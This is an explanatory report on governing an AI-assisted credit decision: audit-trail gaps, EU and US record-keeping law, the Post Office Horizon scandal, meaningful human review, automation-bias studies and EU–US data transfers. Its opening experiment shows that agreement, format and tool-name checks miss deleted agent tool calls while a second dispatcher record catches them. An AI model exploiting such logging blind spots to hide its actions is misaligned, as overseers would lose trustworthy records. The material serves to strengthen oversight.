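Khatchadourian tested whether common checks would detect incomplete capture. On 6 September 2026, he had two small models, Qwen 3.5 and Granite 4.1 3B, compare invented account figures. Each model ran eight cases three times, for a total of 48 runs. In four cases, the model needed three tools to look up the ledger amount, the statement amount and the permitted difference. In the other four, the prompt contained all the figures and the tools were optional. Each model made the same decision and followed the same full path in all three runs of every case.

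He then made two damaged copies of the records, one without the first tool call of each run and one without any tool calls, and applied four checks to the original and both copies.

| Check | Original: runs flagged | First call deleted: runs flagged | All calls deleted: runs flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement between runs | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Correct format | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
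| Required tool names present | 0 of 48 | 24 of 48 | 24 of 48 |
| Match with a second record | 0 of 48 | 48 of 48 | 48 of 48 |

The three records of each case agreed perfectly because all three had lost the same tool calls. The format check passed because an empty list of calls is a valid list. The check for required tool names detected the loss only in the 24 runs where the case required tools. The models had also used tools in the other 24 runs, but the check missed the loss there because those tools were not listed as required.

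The second record came from the dispatcher, the part of the software that carries out tool calls. The dispatcher recorded each call when it finished, before another part of the program wrote the log. Comparing the two records is simple, and any lender that runs its own agent software could do it.

The experiment doesn't show how often real logs lose calls, since Khatchadourian made all the deletions himself. The two records also came from the same program, so a fault that affected both would have gone unnoticed. He has not tested fully independent records. A lender may already have some, because the operator of a credit register can list the queries it received, and a model provider's usage figures show how much the lender sent. If the provider charged for 10,400 requests in March and the trail contains 10,000, the lender has to find out what happened to the other 400.

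A log can also be misleading if it covers only the requests that reached the model. In Khatchadourian's banking tests, DeepSeek v4.1 Flash had to approve an agent's actions before the software carried them out. The agent proposed 916 actions. The software held back 259 of them because the accompanying files were too large, and one more received no answer. The model answered the other 656, and 644 of those answers were valid decisions, which is 98% of the answers but only 70% of the proposed actions.

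The *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft standard on logging from the European standards body CEN, counts an expected change that does not occur as an event. For the roof lender, one such event would be a case that its agent marked "escalate" but that no staff member received. The software can record this only if someone has configured it to check for a hand-over within, say, a day.

### What the law requires organisations to keep

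The EU AI Act's logging duties, which start to apply to credit scoring in December 2027, are quite general. High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the text in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs must help identify risks and substantial changes, support monitoring after launch and let deployers monitor the system's operation. The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. According to the summary in *EU AI Act* (2025) by the German engineering association VDE, these include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

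For credit scoring, Article 12 doesn't expressly require the lender to log the prompt, the temperature or the name of the loan officer. The draft European standard defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct a "sufficient account" of how the system was functioning, meaning one that lets an authority verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A lender could probably meet that test and still be unable to reconstruct an individual refusal. It needs the fuller record mainly for other duties, such as explaining the decision to the applicant.

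The minimum retention periods vary widely:

| Rule | What the organisation keeps | Minimum period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Articles 19 and 26(6) | Logs that a high-risk system generates automatically | Six months |
| Regulation B (US consumer credit) | The application, the recorded information used to evaluate it, the notice and the reasons | 25 months after the notice |
| 21 CFR Part 11 (US medicines and medical products) | A time-stamped history of entries, changes and deletions in electronic records | As long as the underlying record |
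| Annex 11 (EU medicine manufacturing) | A history of relevant changes and deletions, where the risk justifies it, with reasons | No period of its own |

The AI Act requires providers and deployers of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months. Article 19, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets the rule for providers, and the European Commission's *Article 26* sets it for deployers. Both require a retention period appropriate to the system's purpose, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance must keep the logs with the documentation that financial law already requires, so a bank must also check financial law for its retention period.

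Both articles cover only logs under the organisation's control. The roof lender doesn't have to keep the records on the model provider's servers. It also can't count on finding them later, so its own audit trail has to contain everything it will need.

Six months would be a short time to keep the logs of a loan decision. The applicant may not suspect a mistake until another lender approves her a year later, and unequal treatment shows up only when someone compares many files. Where the harm is irreversible, the draft European standard would have logs kept at least until someone can identify the harm and attribute it.

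The American rule for credit, Regulation B, is more concrete and sets a longer retention period of 25 months. Its phrase "used in evaluating the application" seems to cover the bank statements, the model's summary and the rating, though it is less clear that it covers technical details such as the model's temperature setting. Keeping records for 25 months may be too short, because an applicant has five years to sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A lender that already knows of an investigation or lawsuit must keep the records until the matter ends.

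Drug makers have had explicit audit-trail rules for much longer. Part 11, a 1997 US Food and Drug Administration regulation, requires secure, computer-generated audit trails that record the date and time of each operator's entries and actions. A change must not hide what was there before. If a model labels a side-effect report "not serious" and a reviewer changes the label to "serious", the trail must preserve both labels and the time of the change, provided the report is a record covered by Part 11.

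Under the EU's current Annex 11, manufacturers should consider an audit trail on the basis of a risk assessment, document the reason for each change or deletion, and review the trail regularly. In practice, they keep the trail for as long as the records it covers. EU manufacturers must keep the documents for a batch of medicine for at least five years after certifying it or one year after it expires, whichever is longer. The consultation on the draft Annex 22 also covered a stricter version of Annex 11. Both versions cover computerised systems in general, so a manufacturer that uses a language model has to work out for itself that the prompt and the model snapshot belong in the record.

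Technical standards are supposed to supply such details for the AI Act, but they are not ready. The draft of ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard on AI system logging, in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) calls for log entries in three situations: during normal operation, when automated monitoring detects something such as drift in the model's behaviour, and when a person intervenes. VDE reports that entries about errors must include retries and fallbacks. A rule like that would have exposed the default decisions that Khatchadourian's older software filled in without logging. According to the draft, developers also can't fully know what is important to log until a system is running.

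In *Two standards, one architecture*, standards specialist Smith (2026) reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft, while the European standard that builds on it was still out for comment. DIN, the German standards body, already refers to "ISO/IEC 24970:2026" in *Artificial intelligence*, but lists the European version of ISO/IEC 24970 as an unfinished project. CEN's catalogue gives publication dates of June 2027 for that version and May 2027 for the separate European standard, about half a year before the duties for credit scoring begin.

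When the EU's Official Journal cites a European standard for the AI Act, the law presumes that companies following the standard comply with the requirements it covers. The first such standard covers quality management, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). Lenders designing a logging system currently have no equivalent standard for Article 12's logging requirements.

### The Post Office's Horizon records

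The British Post Office prosecuted its own branch managers based on computer records that they had almost no means of challenging. In 1999, its branches, many run by self-employed subpostmasters, began using an accounting system called Horizon. The technology company Fujitsu supplied the system and kept its detailed records. When Horizon showed a cash shortfall at a branch, the Post Office demanded the difference from the subpostmaster. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that involved Horizon data, about 700 of them in prosecutions by the Post Office itself.

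In December 2019, in *Bates v Post Office (No 6)*, the High Court in London found that errors in the Post Office's Horizon system had created false shortfalls many times. Fujitsu staff could also insert transactions into a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge, and some of these entries looked as if the subpostmaster had made them. Fujitsu protected its archived data with checksums, which work much like hashes. The checksums could show whether anyone had altered the archive, but not whether an entry was correct or who had really made it.

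Subpostmasters had no direct access to this archive. The Post Office could request extracts from Fujitsu, but its contract limited how many it received each year, and it did not always obtain them before taking someone to court. The extracts could also be misleading. In 2013, the Post Office analyst Helen Rose examined a reversed bill payment at a branch in Lepton, Yorkshire. Horizon had reversed the payment automatically after a lost connection, but the standard data suggested that the subpostmaster had reversed it. Rose warned that the same kind of data might be misinterpreted in prosecutions.

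English law made a challenge even harder. Since 2000, courts have presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary, and Fujitsu and the Post Office held the evidence about Horizon. Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster in Bridlington, had no lawyer when the Post Office sued him over a shortfall of about £26,000. In 2007, the judge held that because Castleton had signed the accounts, he had to prove them wrong. He lost, and the Post Office's legal costs of about £321,000 bankrupted him. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, it found that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof.

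Fujitsu also kept a log of known errors, which the Post Office resisted disclosing during the *Bates* litigation. Such a log can matter more than the file on any one case. If the roof lender's software had misread "medium" as "high" for fifty other applicants, the woman who wanted the roof loan could not discover this from her own record, however complete. She, or an expert acting for her, would also need the lender's incident reports and the raw output from her case.

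## When human review counts as real oversight

The roof lender's audit trail can prove that a loan officer took part in the refusal. But an officer who signed after 40 seconds without opening the bank statements had no real chance of catching a mistake.

*Human oversight* of a decision means that, before the decision takes effect, a reviewer can understand the model's output, see the evidence behind it, disagree with it, and change the result. A loan officer who thinks "high" is a measured probability of default, rather than a word the model generated, doesn't understand the output. An officer who sees only the two-paragraph summary can't notice a salary payment that the model missed. An officer whose manager questions every approval below the cut-off will hesitate to disagree. If the software has already sent the decision letter, disagreeing comes too late to change the result.

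Organisations also use "oversight" for practices that lack some of these elements. A signature identifies who answers for the refusal, but the person signing may not have judged it. Staff who monitor the system watch it as a whole, for example to see whether refusals rose after a model update. Monitoring can reveal unequal treatment that no single file shows, but it doesn't include a review of the roof loan itself. Someone does review the loan in an appeal, but only after the refusal and only if the applicant complains, and she may not know she has anything to complain about.

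### What European law expects of the reviewer

Article 14 of the EU AI Act mainly regulates design. The provider, who develops a high-risk system, must build it so that its overseers can understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too heavily on what a machine suggests. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. For credit scoring, both duties start in December 2027, and the roof lender would have to meet both because it is probably both provider and deployer. Article 14 does not require reviewers to override anything, so a system can comply even if every officer always agrees with the model.

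Since 2018, Article 22 of the GDPR has prohibited decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. The prohibition does not apply if a human really takes part in the decision, so lenders have a reason to include a person but to spend as little as possible on that person's time. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the data protection authorities' 2017 guidelines, which require human involvement to be meaningful, "not a token review".

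The roof lender has another reason to keep its decision outside Article 22. The applicant's statements show a trade union subscription and pharmacy bills, and the lender may use such sensitive data in a solely automated decision only with explicit consent or on grounds of substantial public interest.

The EU Court of Justice's SCHUFA judgment, *OQ v Land Hessen* (December 2023), shows that having a person make the final decision may not be enough for real oversight. A lender had refused a loan to a German woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from the credit agency SCHUFA. The agency told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score can itself be the automated decision if the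 lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to explain its method to OQ, and the bank could not do so because it did not have the information.

The ruling's effect on a lender that calculates the score and makes the decision itself is less clear. The gap that worried the Court doesn't arise, because the roof lender can't refer the applicant to another company for the score. But the Court also interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation, and that doesn't obviously depend on who does the calculation. If the lender's officers refuse almost everyone below 580, the applicant can argue that the software decided her case by scoring her 540. The lender's best reply would be files showing that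 officers read the statements and approved people despite low scores.

Regulators enforce Article 22. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, partly for failing to inform drivers properly. According to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software automatically deactivated drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022 over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and the drivers lost their Uber income while their accounts were inactive. Uber has appealed. Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, quotes Uber's reply that its policy includes human reviews, so the courts may have to decide whether those reviews counted as real oversight.

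The EU has not changed Article 22 of the GDPR in 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording it as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. Under that wording, a company could use the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* lists the main points of the position that member states agreed in October 2026, and Article 22 is not among them.

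### "Meaningful human involvement" in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom loosened its rule on 5 February 2026. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, companies may now generally make significant decisions by machine alone if they provide safeguards, though restrictions remain for sensitive data. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it.

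The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has drafted guidance on that phrase. Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) (ADM is automated decision-making), a reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
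- take account of the data and factors behind the decision

The reviewer has to do this for every person, before the decision takes effect, and the organisation should record how. Spot checks are not enough because unchecked decisions remain solely automated. Human involvement in designing the system doesn't count either, because it happened long before the case arose. The ICO consulted on this draft until 29 May and planned a final version for the summer, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. Courts will have to take a later statutory code into account, but it probably won't take effect before 2027.

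The ICO has also examined how employers use automated recruitment tools. Its *Meaningful human involvement* concludes that many of the decisions were in practice solely automated, although most employers told the ICO that the tools only supported their hiring managers' decisions. In its case study, a tool rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone, but spends most of the time on the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated even though the manager clicked on each one. A single process can therefore include real review for some candidates but not for those the tool rates worst.

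EPIC, an American privacy group, has objected that the ICO's guidance is extremely narrow because it covers only decisions that lack meaningful human involvement. Once an officer's review counts as meaningful, the applicant loses the special safeguards for automated decisions, even if the officer reviews carefully but misses the model's mistakes.

### What reviewers do with bad advice

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes research on two kinds of error that people can make when they rely on a machine. They make an error of commission when they follow wrong advice, for example by refusing a loan because of a mistaken "high" risk rating. Missing a problem that the machine did not flag, such as a forged payslip, is an error of omission.

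In December 2023, Jabbour and colleagues published a randomised study in *JAMA* on whether explanations help doctors resist wrong advice from AI. They asked 457 American hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. A good model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with an explanation that highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. The researchers also used deliberately biased models, one of which gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. These lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The highlighted areas often had nothing to do with the diagnosis, but clinicians did not reliably notice the problem. The models and explanations are now old,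 so the exact figures are a poor guide to current systems.

In a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 consecutive hiring or lending decisions, choosing between two applicants each time. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much of a small loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done well.

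About a third of the professionals decided without recommendations. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw recommendations from a "generic" model that used both, and favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly. The screen showed how each characteristic counted for or against an applicant, and the researchers warned the last group that relying on the generic model could lead them to discriminate. These reviewers could therefore understand the output, see the evidence and choose as they liked.

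In the experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues, professionals working without AI favoured women and Germans. With the generic model, they discriminated against women and Italians. The fair model removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias. Participants were equally likely to follow either model, and followed neither very closely. Even when the model gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, when ignoring the grade would have produced 50%. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. But even this weak influence reversed the average gender bias, so reviewers who reject much of a model's advice can still pass on its discrimination.

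The payment rules may have contributed, because most participants would have earned more by following either model than by making their own choices. A lender that punished discrimination might get different results. But in follow-up interviews, 13 participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness.

More recent results suggest that how well people check AI output depends a good deal on the effort it takes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work, and when they viewed AI more favourably. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. The officer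 can easily check a dated list of returned payments, but has to go back to the full statements to check a phrase such as "signs of financial strain".

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) found no clear effect of explanations on reliance in parole decisions. Its 48 participants agreed with the AI in 58.9% of cases without fairness explanations and in 56.6% with them. With so few participants, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a two-point rise in agreement to a fall of more than six points. Agreement also included both correct and incorrect advice, so even a large fall would not have shown better judgement.

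Experts doing familiar work may be harder to mislead. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four others. Many of the nine gave online workers tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a stranger would reoffend. All four negative studies tested experts on tasks that fitted their jobs, and the few studies that found automation bias under such conditions had much weaker evidence of it. Laboratory results from lay people may therefore exaggerate the problem. But the experiments also leave out the daily queue of files, and the ICO's hiring managers glanced at the red candidates even though they were professionals doing their own jobs. Research on time pressure is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, cites one experiment in which time pressure increased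 reliance on the machine and another in which it reduced reliance.

### Whether requiring oversight can do harm

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that such requirements can make matters worse. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Many policies let agencies use risky algorithms on condition that a person oversees the decisions.
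2. The condition protects people only if overseers catch the algorithm's serious mistakes.
3. Overseers can't do this reliably.
4. Officials and the public still trust the system more because a person is involved.
5. Agencies can therefore adopt flawed algorithms that they would otherwise have had to justify or give up.

Green adds that the blame for a bad decision then falls on the caseworker who approved it, while those who chose and built the system avoid responsibility.

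The experiments support his doubts about overseers, with the reservation about experts. The claim that a human presence creates false trust is harder to test, because that would require comparing what agencies adopt with and without an oversight rule. The employers the ICO described are at least a similar case, since they cited their managers' clicks as proof that the rules on automated decisions did not apply to them.

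The conclusion fits Article 22 well, since human involvement alone can take a decision out of the prohibition, but it fits the AI Act less well. Under that Act, a high-risk system must also meet requirements on data quality, accuracy and documentation, and a reviewer's presence doesn't excuse a failure to meet them.

*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) raises a different objection, that the debate focuses on the person using the system. Even if the officer exercises sound judgement, the applicant may have no way to understand or question what happened.

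One way to improve human review is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the model's. This reduces over-reliance on the model, according to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool*. But Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The method also uses up most of the time the model saves, so a lender might use it only for scores near the cut-off.

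A lender can also plant files with known mistakes among the real ones and count how many its officers catch. Airport security does this by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. This would test whether Green's claim that overseers fail holds for the lender's own staff. But the planted mistakes can only resemble errors the lender already knows about.

Adding a second reviewer helps if the two work separately. Suppose each reviewer misses 70% of the model's mistakes. If their misses are independent, only 49% of the mistakes get past both. If the second reviewer sees the same misleading summary and the first reviewer's signature, the figure may stay close to 70%. The AI Act generally requires two people to verify a match separately in remote biometric identification, but it doesn't require this for credit decisions.

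Under Green's proposal for institutional oversight, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm before adopting it and provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and the public would be able to review that case. Gaudeul and colleagues also want organisations to rely less on individual reviewers, and suggest checking overrides for bias. These institutional checks look like better protection against discrimination than individual review, but they can't replace it, because Article 22 and the ICO's criteria apply to each individual decision. The lender has to pay for both, and should test its reviewers as seriously as it tests its model.

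### What the records of 120 files a day can show

Suppose an officer handles 120 files a day, spends an average of 40 seconds on each and overrides the recommended decision in 1% of them. The officer then spends 80 minutes a day reviewing files and overrides about six recommendations in a five-day week.

Nobody can read six months of bank statements in 40 seconds, so an officer who spends 40 seconds on every file isn't checking the evidence. But a 40-second average could also come from 108 files at 10 seconds each and 12 at just over five minutes. If the 108 are clear approvals and the 12 are possible refusals, the officer may be dividing the time sensibly. If some of the 108 are refusals, those applicants are in the same position as the ICO's red candidates. The lender therefore has to check the time spent on each file and which documents the officer opened. Long times are weak evidence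 of review on their own, because a file can stay open while the officer is away.

The override rate is even harder to interpret. Let $e$ be the share of recommendations that are wrong, $c$ the share of those that the officer corrects, and $f$ the share of correct recommendations that the officer wrongly overturns. Then

$$\text{override rate} = e\,c + (1-e)\,f$$

Very different combinations give the same 1%. For 1,000 files, or a little over eight working days:

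| | Wrong recommendations | Corrected by the officer | Correct ones overturned | Overrides | Wrong decisions after review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good model, careful officer | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Poor model, inattentive officer | 100 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 90 |
| Good model, officer with poor judgement | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

A low override rate therefore doesn't prove that reviewers are rubber-stamping or that the model is good. A high rate isn't reassuring either, because in the Joint Research Centre's experiment the professionals overrode the fair model partly to suit their own preferences. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) says the ICO told organisations to flag reviewers who both routinely agree with the system and cannot demonstrate that they have genuinely assessed its outputs.

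To tell the three cases apart, the lender can pick 200 files at random from those the officer left unchanged. An experienced colleague then decides each one from the original statements, without seeing the model's rating or the officer's decision. With the poor model and the inattentive officer, about 18 of the 200 decisions should be wrong. With the good model, none or about two should be wrong, and reviewing the ten overrides would show whether the officer had corrected mistakes or introduced them. A decision has to be counted as wrong if it goes against the lender's own policy on the facts in the file. Repayment can't be the test, because there is no repayment record for applicants who never received the loan.

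The lender can also measure the model's influence on the officer directly. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes a measure of automation bias that counts how often a person abandons a correct initial judgement after seeing wrong advice. For six of the 120 files each day, the lender's software could hide the rating and the score until the officer enters a provisional decision. After 20 working days, the lender would have 120 pairs of decisions from before and after the officer saw the model's output. Once the colleague had established the right answer for each file, the lender could count how often the officer abandoned a correct decision after seeing wrong output.

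## When case data may be sent to a model provider

The loan officer reads the bank statements on the lender's screens, but the model can rate them only after the lender sends them to another company. People call this data sharing, a term that covers four events, each of which raises a different legal question.

| Event | In the roof-loan case | Main legal question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Handing data to a processor | The model provider rates the statements on the lender's instructions | Does a contract bind the provider to those instructions? |
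| Disclosing data to an independent recipient | The lender reports the refusal to a credit agency, which uses it for its own scores | Do both the lender and the agency have a legal basis? |
| Transferring data to another country | The statements go to a data centre in Virginia, or an engineer in Virginia opens them on a server in Dublin | Does a transfer tool cover this recipient? |
| Exposing data to a foreign government's legal reach | The statements stay in Dublin, on servers that an American company controls | Could an American authority order the company to hand them over? |

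One request can involve several of these events. If the lender sends the statements to Virginia, it hands them to a processor and transfers them at the same time. If it uses the provider's data centre in Dublin and nobody outside Europe can open the data, there is no transfer, but the data is still exposed to American law.

The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities order a company under US jurisdiction to produce customer data it controls, wherever the servers are. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress recently renewed, also lets intelligence agencies collect data on foreigners, according to *The Data Deal Propping Up $9.8 Trillion in US-EU Trade Is Fraying* (Scott, 2026).

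European data protection authorities don't treat this exposure as a transfer in itself, because nobody abroad has received anything yet. The lender still has to consider it when choosing a provider, since the GDPR allows it to use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees. Under Article 48, an American order does not by itself make a disclosure lawful in Europe, so a provider might be unable to comply with both American and European law. How much data an authority could obtain depends on what the provider still holds when the order arrives.

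### Legal basis, contract and transfer tool

The lender first needs a *legal basis*, one of six grounds on which the GDPR allows an organisation to use personal data. It can use data it needs to consider the woman's own application, or data it needs for a legitimate interest that outweighs hers. But the pharmacy bills and the union subscription are sensitive data, which the EU's 2023 consumer credit directive excludes from creditworthiness assessments. Member states had to apply that directive from 20 November 2026. A lender that sends complete statements is therefore sending data it isn't allowed to use in the assessment, regardless of where the servers are.

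Next, the lender needs the contract that Article 28 requires between a controller and a processor. The model provider must agree to follow the lender's documented instructions, keep the data secure and confidential, help the lender answer applicants' requests, allow audits, and delete or return the data when the service ends. The provider needs the lender's authorisation to use another processor, such as a cloud company that owns the chips, and must bind that processor to the same obligations. As long as the provider follows the instructions, it can rely on the lender's legal basis.

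If the statements leave the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), the lender also needs a transfer tool. The simplest is an *adequacy decision*, in which the European Commission finds that a country, or certain organisations in it, protects personal data adequately. The lender can then send data there without further authorisation.

Without such a decision, most companies use *standard contractual clauses*, written by the European Commission, in which the recipient promises protection close to the EU's. (Corporate groups can instead have authorities approve binding rules for their internal transfers.) A contract can't bind a foreign government, so the lender has to assess whether local law allows the recipient to keep its promises. If it doesn't, the lender has to add protective measures or stop the transfer.

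Encryption is the usual safeguard, and it works well for backups if only the lender has the key. It offers little protection when data goes to an ordinary model, because the model has to read the text. In 2021 recommendations, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, could not envisage an effective technical measure for cloud services that need readable data in a country with excessive surveillance. Hardware that shields data during processing may offer a way around this.

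The GDPR also has exceptions for particular situations, such as a transfer necessary for a contract with the person. noyb's *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* gives the example of booking a hotel abroad, where the hotel has to receive the guest's name. The roof lender can hardly use this exception, because it could assess the loan without an American model. It also can't easily rely on consent, which must be explicit, informed and freely given, and which the applicant could withdraw.

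Signing with the provider's Irish subsidiary doesn't necessarily avoid the transfer rules. If the subsidiary forwards requests to its American parent, the subsidiary makes the transfer, but the lender still has to check that a transfer tool covers it.

### The EU–US Data Privacy Framework

Several leading model providers are American, so European lenders depend heavily on the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, an adequacy decision from July 2023. It covers only US organisations that certify that they follow its principles, so the lender has to check that its provider has certified. In November 2026, more than 3,700 organisations were taking part (Duball, 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*).

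The EU's Court of Justice annulled the two earlier arrangements, Safe Harbour in 2015 and Privacy Shield in 2020, because of US surveillance laws and because Europeans had no adequate legal remedy against them. Before the third attempt, President Biden issued an executive order limiting bulk surveillance, and the US Justice Department set up a Data Protection Review Court for complaints from Europeans. According to Scott, the court had received only two complaints by May 2026.

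Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the new framework. He argued that the review court depends on the US government and that American agencies collect data in bulk without prior approval from a judge or independent authority. The General Court dismissed his case on 3 September 2025. *General Court Confirms Adequacy of U.S. Data Protection* (Pingen and Wahl, 2025) explains that the General Court required safeguards that were equivalent in substance, but not identical institutions. The General Court accepted the review court partly because its judges can be removed only for a valid reason, and it held that judicial review after bulk collection is enough.

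The General Court assessed US data protection only as it stood when the European Commission adopted the decision in July 2023, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's press release on the case, *Arrêt du Tribunal dans l’affaire T-553/23* (2025). That limit matters more now than it did at the time of the judgment. If US law changes, the Commission has to respond, and it can suspend, amend or repeal the decision.

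Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025, and the case is still pending. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025) lists four grounds. Two concern the rules for appointing and dismissing the review court's judges and the court's creation by executive act rather than by statute. The other two concern the lack of prior authorisation for bulk collection and the US President's power to update its permitted purposes in secret.

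### What Trump v. Slaughter changed

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the main agency that enforces the framework against participating companies. Under a 1935 precedent, a President could remove its commissioners only for cause, such as neglect of duty. President Trump removed the two Democratic commissioners in March 2025. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *SCOTUS Ruling Calls Into Question EU-U.S. Personal Data Flows* (2026), he gave no specific cause, saying only that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court overruled the 1935 precedent in *Trump v. Slaughter*, reasoning that the FTC exercises executive power and the President must therefore control it.

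The privacy group noyb, whose founder Max Schrems brought the cases that ended the two earlier arrangements, wrote to the European Commission the next day. In noyb's *EU-US Data Transfers in light of the Trump v. Slaughter decision* (2026), Schrems argues that because the EU treaties require an independent authority to oversee data protection, a country without one can't offer equivalent protection. The adequacy decision gives this role to the FTC, which it mentions more than 250 times, but US constitutional law now forbids the FTC to be independent. On this argument, a friendlier US administration would not solve the problem. Either all EU member states would have to agree to change the treaties, or the US constitution would have to be amended or reinterpreted.

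Schrems applies the same argument to the review court. He reasons that if Congress can't create an independent executive body, a President can't create one by executive order, and that any later President could revoke the order anyway. He asked for an orderly repeal with transition periods, so that companies would not face the sudden stop that followed the two earlier judgments. Otherwise noyb would go to court, though it had not filed a case when Duball reported on 19 November.

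The EDPB was more cautious. Its chair pointed out in a letter of 31 July that the adequacy decision expressly relies on the old rule about removing commissioners (Talus, 2026, *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*). She asked the European Commission to assess closely whether the ruling affects the framework, but did not call for its repeal.

Officials from both governments defended the framework at a conference in November. Alex Greenstein, who directs it at the US Department of Commerce, saw no practical change because the FTC still can and must enforce companies' promises. He pointed to the FTC's existing orders against companies and its written commitments to the European Commission. He also said the FTC comes late in the complaints process, after the company, an independent dispute body and binding arbitration.

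Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission said the assessment was "ongoing" but largely agreed with Greenstein. She said the ruling mainly concerns the framework's commercial side, not government access to data, and does not affect the GDPR's other transfer tools because other institutions oversee them.

The officials and noyb are partly answering different questions. Greenstein's evidence shows that the FTC still enforces the rules, whereas noyb asks whether the law protects the FTC from a President who wants it to stop enforcing them. Article 45 of the GDPR covers both, since it refers to the existence and effective functioning of independent authorities. Dispute bodies can settle individual complaints, but noyb replies that none has the FTC's broad public enforcement power. Verfassungsblog (2026) finds that removal without cause rules out oversight comparable to the European standard,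 even if the FTC remains free from direct presidential orders. The Supreme Court did not squarely decide whether the FTC remains free from such orders.

On the FTC, noyb seems to have the stronger legal case. The officials' best argument is that EU law requires equivalent protection, not identical institutions. But when the General Court applied that principle to the review court, it relied on that court's judges being removable only for a valid reason, and the FTC's commissioners have now lost that safeguard.

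Its argument about the review court is weaker. The Supreme Court limited what Congress may impose on a President, but a President may still be able to restrict his own officials while his order stands. The General Court accepted that order in 2025, even though a President could already revoke it. The Court of Justice may take a stricter view in Latombe's appeal.

The adequacy decision remains valid until the European Commission repeals it or a court annuls it, as noyb acknowledges. The roof lender can therefore rely on it today, but should also sign standard contractual clauses, as WSGR Data Advisor suggests. Those clauses would help if the framework failed because the FTC was no longer independent. They would help much less if the Court of Justice found American surveillance law inadequate, because the lender has to assess the same law before using them. WSGR Data Advisor is also less sure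 than Klingvall that the clauses would be unaffected by a loss of FTC independence, because companies have generally assumed an independent FTC in those assessments.

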